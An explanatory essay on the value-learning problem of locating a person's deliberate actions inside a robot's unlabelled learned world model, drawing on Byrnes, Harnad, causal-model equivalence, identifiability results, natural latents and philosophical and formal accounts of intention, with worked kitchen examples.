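# Finding a person's deliberate actions in a learned, unlabelled world model

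## The problem: a robot watches a person cook

Value learning is the part of AI safety research that tries to have an AI system learn what people want, so that programmers don't have to write it all down. In most of this work, the system observes what people choose to do, then infers what they would have to value for those choices to make sense. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes this as the main approach and worries that people care about far more than their actions reveal. The system also needs a person's choices as data before it can infer anything from them, but a system that has learned to predict its camera feed may contain nothing that marks which events were the person's choices.

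In 2021 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, illustrated the problem with a robot watching a person cook. The robot has to work out what the person is trying to do. When the person soaks some lentils, Pattern 957823 becomes active inside the robot, along with Pattern 5672928, Pattern 657192 and many more. Some combination of these may correspond to the person deliberately pouring water over lentils, and others may correspond to the glare on a wet bowl. The designers can't tell which is which from the numbers, so they can't make the robot "learn from the person's deliberate actions" until someone finds those actions among the patterns.

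### World models and unlabelled variables

A world model is the part of a system that predicts what will happen and what the system will observe. Byrnes pictures the robot's world model as a gigantic Bayesian network, which is a set of variables joined by arrows, each with a probability table given the variables that point to it. Multiplying the tables together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

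$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

A toy kitchen with four variables and invented numbers illustrates this. Let $L$ mean "someone is preparing lentils". Arrows run from $L$ to three things the robot can detect: running water ($W$), a bowl on the counter ($B$) and the rattle of dry lentils ($R$). $L$ starts with a probability of 0.1, and the tables are as follows.

| | If $L$ is true | If $L$ is false |
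|---|---|---|
| Running water, $W$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bowl on the counter, $B$ | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Rattle, $R$ | 0.7 | 0.05 |

The robot never observes $L$. It's a latent variable, meaning one that the model infers and never observes directly. When the robot sees the bowl and hears the water, Bayes's rule gives

$$P(L \mid W,B)=\frac{0.1\times 0.8\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.8\times 0.9+0.9\times 0.2\times 0.3}\approx 0.57$$

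and the probability of a rattle goes from about 0.12 to about 0.42. So the latent variable is useful. It carries information from the bowl and the tap to a sound that hasn't happened yet.

If we replace "someone is preparing lentils" with $Z_{41}$, every number above stays the same, because the arithmetic doesn't use the English phrase, which is there only to help the reader. A programmer who builds a network by hand labels its variables with phrases like this. When a learning process creates the variables, nobody labels them. We call such a model "unlabelled" because its variables carry no names or meanings that the designers can read.

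Such variables come from predictive learning, in which the system predicts its next input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and adjusts itself to shrink the error. Pixels along the border of an object tend to change together, so the model can track the border with one variable instead of predicting each pixel separately. Some borders move together, and another variable can track the whole clump. Certain clumps approach other clumps just before many small things fall into a bowl, and that regularity can get its own variable. Byrnes describes the system as finding patterns in its sensory inputs and motor outputs, then patterns in those patterns, and so on.

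The words "border", "clump" and "bowl" are again notes for the reader. A learned variable need not correspond to an English word. If the training footage only ever showed a certain ladle in a certain person's hand, one variable might represent both. The concept "deliberate action" could be represented by a single variable or spread across thousands.

The robot's model might still correctly predict that the person will leave the lentils overnight and come back in the morning to drain them, which is hard to do without tracking something about the person's plan. The designers can describe that information in English, but they don't yet have a way to locate it inside the model.

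### What learning from demonstration takes for granted

To see where the missing address bites, it helps to look at what a value-learning algorithm takes as input. Inverse reinforcement learning is the best-known family. The algorithm receives a list of pairs

$$(s_1,a_1),\ (s_2,a_2),\ (s_3,a_3),\dots$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$ and $a_t$ is what the demonstrator did in it. It then looks for goals under which those would have been sensible things to do. One common version supposes that the person picks action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. Here $Q(s,a)$ measures how well the action serves the person's goals in the long run, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The algorithm adjusts its guess about the goals until the actions on the list come out as likely.

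All of this needs the $a$ column. In a typical experiment, the demonstrator moves a joystick and the software fills in the column by logging the joystick. The robot in the kitchen has no such log. It has a stream of camera frames and the values of its own latent variables, $z_t$. It lacks a function $g$ that computes the person's action from those values, so that $a_t=g(z_t)$. Such a function is a pointer, which is a specification that picks out one thing in a world model so that a goal or learning rule can refer to it.

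A bad pointer $g$ is hard to notice because the algorithm still runs and returns an answer. Suppose that, in the minute when the person pours the water, they also sneeze and knock a spoon off the counter with an elbow. If $g$ passes along the spoon's fall as an action, the algorithm will treat it as something the person intended and adjust its guess about their goals to fit. If $g$ picks up only hand movements, the decision to leave the lentils alone all night will be missing from the list of actions.

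Byrnes gave Vanessa Kosoy's 2018 research agenda as an example of work that presupposes the missing piece. Kosoy looks for mathematical guarantees about what learning systems will do. In one idea from the agenda, "demonstration", the AI watches a human pursue their values and deduces the values from the behaviour. Another is called "learning by teaching". Byrnes said that both seem to rely on code that tells the AI how to model a human, and that he couldn't see how either would work if the whole world model consists of unlabelled patterns. He made the same complaint about much of the discussion of inverse reinforcement learning.

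This objection weakens Kosoy's agenda less than it first seems to. Kosoy replied that human actions could enter the system through specific channels, and Byrnes granted that he may have been picturing the wrong scene. If the person is at a keyboard, every keystroke can count as a deliberate action by design. The objection still holds for a robot that has to learn by watching. Kosoy has also revised the agenda since 2018. *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* (2023) describes a later protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, which is meant to learn the user's values reliably and act on them.

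### How this differs from Harnad's symbol grounding problem

Byrnes calls his difficulty a symbol-grounding problem. The name partly fits, but it already referred to a different problem, and the two are easy to confuse.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the older problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), where he challenged the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. Such a program might hold the token HORSE and rules for combining it with other tokens. People reading the output take HORSE to mean horses. Harnad asked how it could mean anything to the program itself, when the interpretation seems "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

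Harnad gave two versions of an analogy. In the hard one, a person has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, which defines characters only with other characters. In the version he thought impossible, the person has the same dictionary but no first language. Harnad used this second version to describe a purely symbolic mind.

Harnad proposed grounding symbols in the senses. The system would keep analogue copies of its sensory input and use them to learn a detector for the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything they might be confused with. The name "horse" would attach to that detector. New symbols could then be defined by combining grounded ones. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra on first seeing one. Harnad suggested using connectionist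 networks, now called neural networks, to learn the detectors.

Harnad's problem concerns a machine whose symbols, such as HORSE, have meaning only for its programmers. The kitchen robot presents the reverse problem, because its model may represent lentils, water and the person's next action very well while its designers can't find any of those representations. The robot does fairly well by Harnad's 1990 standards, since its learned detectors are connected to a camera. He even listed avoiding the symbol grounding problem as a strength of connectionist networks, provided they aren't meant to be symbol systems. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) likewise takes his argument to apply only to symbolic AI. It contrasts him with the philosopher John Searle, whose 1980 Chinese Room argument (a man follows rules for answering Chinese messages and understands none of them) also criticised neural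 networks.

Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, still holds that large language models lack direct sensorimotor grounding and don't understand what they produce. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), he thinks training on images as well as text only replaces the Chinese/Chinese dictionary with a Chinese/image dictionary, because the system encodes the images statistically too. One could make the same objection about the robot, whose camera frames are also just numbers.

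The robot's designers have to find the pattern that tracks the pouring of the water, whether or not the objection succeeds in showing that the robot understands nothing in Harnad's sense. For the pointer problem, "understanding" only has to mean that the model predicts well and carries the relevant information somewhere. The designers can therefore leave the traditional symbol grounding problem unsolved. Müller (2025), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, states that problem as how a system could acquire meaning for its symbols when the part that manipulates them is merely syntactic. He finds this version unsatisfactory and looks for better ones.

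Two details from the 1990 paper do carry over, and the first is the role of a teacher. In Harnad's account, a network would learn its horse detector from sensory copies together with feedback that gives their names, such as someone telling it "horse". This feedback shapes the detector, and it also lets anyone who later inspects the system know which output is the horse detector, a side effect Harnad had no reason to dwell on. Purely predictive learning has no such teacher. Harnad's feedback is an example of a grounding signal, which is information from outside the learned model that ties some of its variables to a known meaning.

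Harnad also notes that people do decipher ancient languages and secret codes, which is close to the hard version of his dictionary task. They can do this because they already have a first language and experience of the world, and they use clues such as word frequencies and guesses about what an enemy government would write about. The robot's designers are in a similar position, because they know what kitchens are like and what people do in them. So Harnad's argument gives no reason to think the search inside the robot is hopeless, though the designers can't assume that the robot's model contains anything like words, as a codebreaker can with a text.

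### The assumption that the robot learns from scratch

Byrnes's scene depends on his stated default assumption that the system learns its entire world model from scratch. It starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) or something equivalent, and learns everything it knows about people from data. He makes this assumption because he thinks the cortex starts out in roughly that condition and learns its world model within a lifetime, and that people could plausibly build advanced AI along similar lines. This is a reason to take the case seriously, but it doesn't show that every advanced system will be like this, and Byrnes doesn't claim it does.

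Koen Holtman, who works on safe designs for AI planning systems, objected that learning everything from scratch is a fashion in machine-learning theory, and that the engineers who build industrial robots and self-driving cars never stopped writing parts of their world models by hand. Older robots had very limited sensors, and programmers often hand-wrote the steps that turned the signals into a description of the surroundings. Holtman considered it almost routine software engineering to build a Bayesian network in which a programmer writes some of the tables and machine learning fills in the others. He also used the brain to argue against Byrnes. Even if the connection strengths in the visual cortex begin at random (he wasn't sure they do), evolution has fixed the broad wiring, which is a kind of built-in knowledge.

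Byrnes's answer was that the robot's world model has to keep growing. Even if programmers put in five million labelled variables, the robot has to add unlabelled ones of its own when it walks into a new room or invents a new concept. One might stand for a chess tactic it has just thought of, another for the particular piece of Styrofoam stuck to its leg.

Holtman thought this misread his proposal. In his designs, a single variable typically represents a very large part of the world's state, and the functions connecting these variables contain all the learned detail. His safety modifications act on the variables, so nobody has to decode the functions. That may well be a good way to build safety features into a planner, but it doesn't help much with finding the person's actions in the lentil example. If one variable represents the entire state of the kitchen, the pouring of the water is still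 unlabelled somewhere inside it.

The lentil problem requires only that learning, rather than a programmer, created the particular variables that track what people do, which is a weaker assumption than Byrnes's. Harnad thought that some category detectors may be innate, but that evolution could hardly anticipate every category a person would need, so learning has to supply most of them. A robot could similarly have hand-written physics and a hand-written floor plan, and its designers would still have the same problem. A built-in model of people would make the assumption false, provided the robot kept using it.

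## Why accurate prediction does not label the person's actions

Accurate prediction need not label a person's actions. Even if a model must represent what a cook is doing to forecast the cook well, the cook's actions needn't stand out in it. The argument for this has two premises.

The first premise is that training rewards only prediction. If the robot's predicted frames are correct, it makes no difference whether "the person decides to soak the lentils" has its own variable. This is slightly too strong, because the network's layout and size also favour some internal variables over others. They can make the variables neater, but they don't label them.

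The second premise is that models with different internal variables can predict equally well. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, credit the philosopher W. V. O. Quine with popularising the idea that two models can agree on every testable prediction and still have radically different internal structures.

So training alone doesn't determine which variables the model will contain or what they stand for. Under some assumptions, sufficiently rich data can sometimes determine the variables, but it can't determine what they stand for, because the data contains no labels.

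The argument does not apply to the robot's own inputs and outputs. Engineers wired up the camera and the motors, so they know which number is the brightness of the top-left pixel and which is the command to the left elbow. The robot's own actions are therefore labelled from the start. A person's actions have no such labels, because the robot receives only changes in pixels and has to infer the rest.

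Byrnes (2021) drew the same contrast in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. At a shared keyboard, the human's action and the AI's are values of the same known variable. When the two make onion soup together, the AI moves a robot arm and the human moves a human arm, so their actions don't match up as simply. Byrnes allowed that someone might find a way to map one onto the other, but he declined to open "that can of worms".

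### A decision, a hand and some water

The second premise is easiest to check in a very small kitchen. The robot's camera can detect whether the person's hand moves ($M$) and whether the water in the bowl rises ($W$). Behind both is a latent variable $D$, the person's decision to soak the lentils. $D$ is true half the time. $M$ matches $D$ with probability 0.9, $W$ matches $D$ with probability 0.8, and once $D$ is known, $M$ carries no further information about $W$. (A voice-controlled tap would make this plausible: the person decides, reaches for the lentils and tells the tap to run.) The probability that the hand moves and the water rises is

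$$P(M{=}1,W{=}1)=0.5\times 0.9\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.1\times 0.2=0.37$$

The probability that neither happens is also 0.37, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.13. If every occasion is a fresh draw, these four probabilities are all the robot can learn about $M$ and $W$ by watching, however long it watches.

We can get the same probabilities by deleting $D$ and drawing an arrow straight from $M$ to $W$. The hand moves half the time, and the water rises with probability 0.74 if the hand moves and 0.26 if it doesn't. Both happen with probability $0.5\times 0.74=0.37$, and the other three probabilities match too. In this network, the hand turns the tap. Reversing the arrow also gives the same probabilities. With $W\to M$, the water rises half the time, and the hand moves in response with probability 0.74 if the water rises and 0.26 if it doesn't, perhaps to pull the bowl away before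 it overflows. A robot using any of these three networks would make the same predictions and get the same score in training, though only one of the networks contains a decision.

The networks do give different answers about interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside, written $do(M{=}0)$, instead of observing its value. To work out its effect, one deletes every arrow into $M$, fixes $M$ at 0 and leaves the other probability tables alone. Suppose somebody holds the person's hand still. In the $D$ network the decision still reaches the tap by voice, so $P(W{=}1)=0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.2=0.5$, as before. In the $M\to W$ network the probability drops to 0.26. In the $W\to M$ network it stays at 0.5, so holding the hand still doesn't separate that network from the $D$ network. Blocking the water does:

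| Network | $P(W{=}1)$ after $do(M{=}0)$ | $P(M{=}1)$ after $do(W{=}0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $D\to M$ and $D\to W$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $M\to W$ | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| $W\to M$ | 0.5 | 0.26 |

A robot could tell all three networks apart if it could hold the hand still on some occasions and block the water on others, but a robot that only watches can't run either experiment.

Even that robot wouldn't have pinned down $D$. Let $a$ be the probability that $M$ matches $D$, and $b$ the probability that $W$ does. The hand and the water agree 74% of the time, which requires $ab+(1-a)(1-b)=0.74$, or equivalently

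$$(2a-1)(2b-1)=0.48$$

The original values, $a=0.9$ and $b=0.8$, satisfy this, as do $a=0.8$ and $b=0.9$ and every pair in between. At one extreme, $a=1$ and $b=0.74$, and $D$ is a copy of the hand movement. All these versions produce the same table of observations and the same results from both interventions.

They would matter a great deal to a system that used $D$ as its record of the person's choices. When the hand moves but the water doesn't rise, the probability that the person had decided to soak the lentils is $0.5\times 0.9\times 0.2/0.13\approx 0.69$ with the original values and 0.31 with $a$ and $b$ swapped. The movement is therefore probably a decision that failed at the tap under the original values, but probably a stray movement under the swapped ones, and more footage of hands and water would not show which is right.

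### How far the toy example generalises

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, give a complete test of when two causal graphs over the same variables predict equally well. They call two graphs equivalent if each can produce every probability distribution that the other can, given suitable parameters. They proved that this holds exactly when the graphs link the same pairs of variables and have the same "uncoupled head-to-head nodes", which are variables where arrows meet from two variables that aren't linked to each other. So $A\to B\to C$, $A\leftarrow B\to C$ and $A\leftarrow B\leftarrow C$ are all equivalent. The graph $A\to B\leftarrow C$ isn't equivalent to them, because it makes $A$ and $C$ independent until someone observes $B$. The result is still standard, and *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) restates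 it in the current terms, "skeleton and v-structures".

$M\to W$ and $W\to M$ have the same single link and no meeting arrows, so they pass the test. Comparing the $D$ network with them is harder because only it includes $D$. In *Equivalent Causal Models*, Beckers (2020) points out that the usual notion of equivalence doesn't apply to fully specified models with different variables. He proposes calling such models equivalent when they agree on all the essential causal information that their shared variables can express. By that standard the $D$ network and $M\to W$ would differ, because moving the hand affects the water in only one of them. But that is a difference in what would happen under intervention. Verma and Pearl also extended their test to graphs with hidden variables by comparing only the dependencies among the observed variables, and that version puts the three kitchen networks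 in the same class.

Interventions shrink these classes in a predictable way. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) adds a node for each intervention, with an arrow to the variable it targets, and then compares links and meeting arrows as before. If $I$ is an intervention on the hand, the $W\to M$ graph contains $I\to M\leftarrow W$, where two arrows meet, while the $M\to W$ graph contains $I\to M\to W$, where none do. Because of this difference, holding the hand still distinguishes the two graphs.

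These results concern arrows between given variables. The robot has a harder job because it has to invent the variables. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) studied whether learning without labels can recover the real factors behind a set of images. Informally, a representation is usually called "disentangled" if changing one real factor changes only one learned variable.

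They proved that this is impossible in general. Take any model whose images come from two or more independent continuous factors. There are infinitely many ways to scramble those factors into new ones such that every new factor depends on every old one, while the new factors have the same joint distribution as the old and generate the same images. The simplest case uses two independent bell-curve variables. Let $U$ be how strongly the person wants soaked lentils and $V$ be how bright the kitchen is, and define

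$$U'=\frac{U+V}{\sqrt2},\qquad V'=\frac{U-V}{\sqrt2}$$

$U'$ and $V'$ are again independent, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. A model that uses them can recover $U$ and $V$ by arithmetic to render each frame, so its frames are just as good. But each of its variables mixes the person's wishes with the lighting. More data won't help, because both models would fit even infinite data perfectly, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) emphasises.

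A proof that something is impossible for arbitrary data may have little bearing on real data, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors, such as small pictures of simple shapes. They used six methods designed to encourage disentanglement, each at six strengths and with 50 random starting points. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models were well disentangled, but the researchers couldn't reliably identify these without the true labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on another data set. This result is more worrying for the robot's designers than the proof, because they might have a good model among their candidates and would need labels to recognise it.

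The theorem does not rule out every approach. It covers only models whose factors are independent of one another, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result without that condition. It also allows a learner to succeed if it has suitable built-in preferences and the data match them. Finally, it assumes that the learner sees separate samples, whereas a robot watching video sees the order of events. Other researchers have used that order, including those who learn codes for the change from one frame to the next.

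### When the data do identify the hidden variable

The $D$ network's probabilities can vary without changing its predictions because it has only two observations, but a third can determine them. Suppose the camera also detects whether the person fetches the jar of lentils ($J$), and $J$ matches $D$ with probability 0.7, independently of the hand and the water given $D$. The robot can count how often each pair agrees: 74% for hand and water, 66% for hand and jar, and 62% for water and jar.

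Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Each of these is a product of two unknown strengths, where the strength of the hand is $2a-1$ and the others follow the same pattern. Multiplying the two products that involve the hand and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves the hand's strength squared:

$$(2a-1)^2=\frac{0.48\times 0.32}{0.24}=0.64$$

So $2a-1$ is 0.8 or −0.8, and $a$ is 0.9 or 0.1. This rules out the rival version with $a=0.8$. The two remaining solutions are the same model, except that one has the values of $D$ swapped, so that 1 means "decided not to soak". Statisticians call this label swapping.

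This calculation relies on the symmetry of the toy numbers, but the general result doesn't. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, built on a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal about three-way tables. They considered a hidden variable with $r$ possible values and a set of yes/no observations that are independent once the hidden value is given. With at least

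$$2\lceil \log_2 r\rceil+1$$

such observations, the data fix all the probabilities, up to a renaming of the $r$ values. The brackets mean "round up". Two hidden values need three observations, and a thousand need only 21. A variable that the data fix in this way is identifiable.

The guarantee is "generic", meaning it can fail for some combinations of probabilities, but those have zero volume among all possible combinations. The result also assumes that we already know $r$. Allman and colleagues explicitly leave finding it to others, and a robot's designers won't know how many decisions a cook can make.

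Independence is the most doubtful assumption in a kitchen with an ordinary tap, where the hand turns the tap and the tap raises the water. When we know that the person has decided to soak the lentils, the water still depends on the hand, because a hand that slips leaves the bowl dry. Grouping can sometimes fix this. Allman and colleagues combine observations that depend on each other into larger ones, until they have three groups that are independent given the hidden variable. The hand and the water could form one group, the trip to the cupboard a second, and draining the lentils the next morning a third.

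The same method works for sequences described by a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes step by step and each observation depends only on the state at that moment. With ten hidden states and two possible values per observation, 19 consecutive observations are enough for generic identification. With four possible values, five are enough. This is encouraging for video, which provides long sequences of very detailed observations. However, the cook would have to behave like a hidden Markov model, and the designers would have to know how many states it has.

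Even if the data completely determine a variable in the robot's model, the designers still have to find out what it represents. If a recipe lies open on the counter whenever the person soaks lentils, the variable behind the hand, the water and the jar could be the recipe, or equally a request from somebody in the next room. Identification in this sense establishes that something with two values explains why the observations go together. To count as a decision, the variable would also have to be related in the right way to how the person responds to consequences, but the equations contain no information about that relation or about which of the two values means yes.

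### Do capable learners end up with the same concepts?

The best reply to this argument is that real learners don't pick their variables at random from all the mathematically possible ones. They may settle on much the same concepts as people do because those concepts are useful for prediction. If so, a robot that had learned to predict what happens in kitchens well would have a concept very like "the person is soaking lentils".

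Wentworth and Lorell give several kinds of evidence against the idea that a model's variables could be just anything. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the candidate meanings before hearing the word. Researchers find apparent representations of human concepts inside neural networks, and separately trained networks seem to converge on similar representations. Some of this evidence is biased in favor of the conclusion, since people who grow up together share a language and networks trained on human writing learn from text that already contains human concepts. The evidence still counts, but a robot trained only on camera footage would be a harder test.

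Wentworth and Lorell also found conditions that guarantee agreement. In their setting, two agents make identical predictions about a pair of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must account for the whole relationship between the observations, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given its value, a condition they call mediation. The guarantee is that one agent's latent variable is a function of the other's, whichever mediating latent variable the other uses.

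A second condition, redundancy, requires that either observation alone be enough to determine the latent variable. A latent variable that satisfies both conditions is called a "natural latent". One example is the temperature of a gas in a container. Two well-separated chunks of the gas are independent given the temperature, and measuring either chunk is enough to find the temperature very accurately.

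In outline, these conditions suffice because a latent variable that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ carries all the information they share. Any other variable that can be read off either observation alone is part of that shared information, so the mediating variable determines it.

Redundancy is also necessary. The other agent can use $X_1$ itself as its latent variable, because once $X_1$ is known, it gives no further information about $X_2$. The $M\to W$ kitchen network does this, using the hand movement where the $D$ network uses a decision. For an agent's own variable to translate into such a model, the variable must be recoverable from $X_1$. Since the other agent might equally have used $X_2$, it must be recoverable from $X_2$ too.

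The results also hold approximately, so one can measure how far $D$ is from meeting the conditions exactly. $D$ satisfies mediation by construction but does not fully satisfy redundancy. It starts with one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin toss. After the robot sees the hand, 0.47 bits remain, and after it sees only the water, 0.72 bits remain. The theorem guarantees that any rival model's latent variable will determine $D$ to within twice the larger figure, or 1.44 bits. This guarantee is useless here because $D$ had only one bit of uncertainty to begin with.

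A model must contain much more information about a decision that leaves many traces. Suppose one batch of footage from the evening and another from the next morning each contain five independent clues that match $D$ with probability 0.9. A majority vote within a batch is wrong less than 1% of the time, so either batch leaves at most about 0.07 bits of uncertainty about $D$. Any model that fully explains the connection between the evening and the morning must then determine $D$ to within about 0.14 bits.

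The argument from convergence is partly right. It works best for decisions with conspicuous, lasting effects, and is weaker for a decision to leave the lentils alone or for distinguishing knocking a spoon off the counter from tossing it. Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only when the observations are independent given some quantity that can be computed with certainty from each observation alone.

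Even in the favourable case, the theorem proves only that $D$ is some function of the rival model's variables. The robot's designers lacked this function, $g$, to begin with, and proving that it exists doesn't identify it. Besides the decision, the evening and the morning share such things as the colour of the bowl, the layout of the room and the height of the person. Any variable that explains the whole connection between them must encode the decision together with all of these, and nothing marks which part of the variable is the decision. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents who want to communicate still have the "hard work of figuring out" which words go with which natural latents.

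The example of the babies illustrates the same gap. A baby may have the concept of a dog before anyone says "dog", which is why it needs only a few examples to learn the word, but it does need those few. If capable learners converge on human concepts, the robot's designers might likewise need only a handful of labelled cases of a person acting deliberately instead of millions, but they would still have to provide that handful.

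### Does every capable agent contain a usable world model?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's behaviour. If that result held for the kitchen robot, the designers could apparently extract its model of the person without reading its internal patterns.

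The method is to give the agent choices. The agent receives a goal of the form "achieve either this sequence of outcomes or that one", where the two sequences exclude each other. If it is competent, its first move reveals which sequence is more likely to succeed. By repeating this with carefully chosen pairs, one can work out $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ taken in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Let $n$ be the greatest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and let $\delta$ be the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. The error in the extracted probability is then at most

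$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

When the true probability is 0.5, goals run up to 101 steps and the shortfall is at most 10%, the error is at most about 0.075. There is no such guarantee for agents that optimise only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any information about the probabilities from these agents' behaviour, because an agent can behave perfectly without having learned them.

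They also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The method still recovered the probabilities with low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem requires an environment with a finite number of states, fixed rules and a route from every state to every other. It also requires the agent to observe the state fully, so it doesn't apply to the kitchen, where the robot sees pixels and the person's decision is hidden. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent that sees only part of its environment would have to learn about latent variables.

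The larger difficulty is that the method starts from a list of named states and actions. Someone must be able to specify $s'$ before asking the agent whether it would rather bring about $s'$ or something else. The procedure then fills in the probabilities that connect the states on the list. It can't discover that one of the robot's internal patterns means "the person has decided to soak the lentils" unless that state is already on the list, and adding it requires the pointer that the designers don't have. The actions in the theorem are the agent's own, which the designers already know how to locate.

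The procedure produces an approximation of how the environment behaves, which may differ from any model the agent uses internally. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant that recovers the agent's own model, if the agent has one and acts consistently with it. Neither version settles every causal question. If two variables $X$ and $Y$ change within the same time step, almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible both with $X$ causing $Y$ and with $Y$ causing $X$, so the direction of cause is ambiguous, as it was with the hand and the water.

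## What makes a movement a deliberate action

A deliberate action, which philosophers usually call an intentional action, is something a person does for a reason, as opposed to a reflex, an accident or a movement imposed from outside. This definition is hard to apply because the camera records the movement but not the reason, which the robot's designers have to work out.

### Raising an arm

When a person raises an arm, the arm goes up. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* asks what is left over if we subtract the second fact from the first. An arm can also go up because of a spasm, or because somebody else lifts it, so what is left over seems to be what the designers want to find.

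*Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* (2022) disputes that use of the passage. On this reading, the question belongs to an imagined interlocutor, and Wittgenstein rejects it because it rests on what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. If so, an action isn't a movement plus something extra, and a designer who searches the robot's variables for that extra thing could be looking for something that doesn't exist.

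Elizabeth Anscombe proposed a test in *Intention* (1957) that needs no such ingredient. An action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. If we ask the cook why they are pouring water, they can answer "to soften the lentils". "No particular reason" is also an acceptable answer. The question doesn't apply if the cook says "I didn't know I was doing that", or can only tell us what made the movement happen, as with a sneeze.

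Whether a movement is intentional depends on how we describe it. One tilt of the jug may cover the lentils and also soak a recipe card. The cook can say why they are covering the lentils but doesn't know they are soaking the card. The same movement is therefore intentional under one description and unintentional under the other, so a detector that only labels each movement intentional or unintentional would leave out information the value learner needs.

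Anscombe's test works well for a person who can answer questions, but it doesn't settle which of several available reasons someone acted on. A cook might want exercise, know that walking to the shop provides it, and still go only because the salt has run out. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person acts for a reason when the right desire and belief cause the action.

Davidson also gave the best-known counterexample, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) retell in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. A climber knows that he can save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

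The climber's case shows that searching the robot's model for a wish followed by a matching movement can turn up movements that aren't deliberate. One common fix is to also require that the reason keep guiding the movement while it happens. If the climber had let go on purpose, he could have stopped when his companion found a foothold.

### Two definitions in causal models

Computer scientists have tried to turn these ideas into formulas but have not agreed on a result. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a consensus definition of intention as an open problem and cites Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook on multiagent systems, which called the attempt "the road to hell". Two of the attempts are precise enough to test on the kitchen example.

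Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner separate two questions: whether a person intended an action, and which outcomes they intended to bring about by it. Let $EU(a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$, which means how good its possible outcomes are for the person, weighted by how likely the person thinks they are. The person intended $a$ if they did it, had at least one alternative, and

$$EU(a)\ \ge\ EU(a')\quad\text{for every available } a'$$

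Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the requirement of an alternative to deal with the climber, arguing that he had no other option when he let go. That gives the right verdict, but only because we already judged that the upset climber had lost control. The formula includes no test for whether someone has an option.

Their second definition rests on the thought that a person who is trying to achieve something loses the motive to act once it is going to happen anyway. Let $EU(a';\,O\leftarrow O_a)$ be the expected utility of doing $a'$ instead, while an intervention gives the variables $O$ the values they would have had under $a$. The person intends to affect $O$ by doing $a$ if some set $O'$ that includes $O$ satisfies

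$$EU(a)\ \le\ \max_{a'\in R}\ EU(a';\,O'\leftarrow O'_a)$$

and no smaller part of $O'$ does. $R$ is the set of alternatives that we compare $a$ with. Of the values that $O$ might take, the person intends the one they like best.

Suppose the cook can pour the water or leave the lentils dry. Soft lentils are worth 10 to them, a wet recipe card costs 2 and the effort of pouring costs 1. This time the cook has seen the card and knows it will get wet. Pouring is worth 7 and leaving the lentils dry is worth 0, so the cook intended to pour. We can then test each outcome by guaranteeing it:

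| What happens anyway | Value of not pouring | Better than pouring (7)? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The lentils soften | 10 | Yes |
| The card gets wet | −2 | No |
| Both | 8 | Yes, but the lentils alone are enough |

The cook intended to soften the lentils but not to wet the card. Definitions of this kind easily handle foreseen side effects, which have been difficult for logics of intention to handle. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that earlier logics still imply that people intend too many of the consequences they foresee, and builds a new logic to reduce the problem.

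Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the central idea and add the role of chance. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing, and consider each "setting", or way that the chance events might turn out. A person with policy $\pi$ intentionally causes the outcome of $O$ in setting $e$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$, a set of variables $Y$ that includes $O$, and a collection of settings $W$ that includes $e$, such that

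$$EU(\pi)\ \le\ EU(\hat\pi;\ Y\leftarrow Y_\pi \text{ in the settings } W)$$

and no smaller choice of variables or settings would do. (Strictly, each variable gets its own collection of settings.) Without chance events, the kitchen has only one setting, and the table gives the same verdicts as before.

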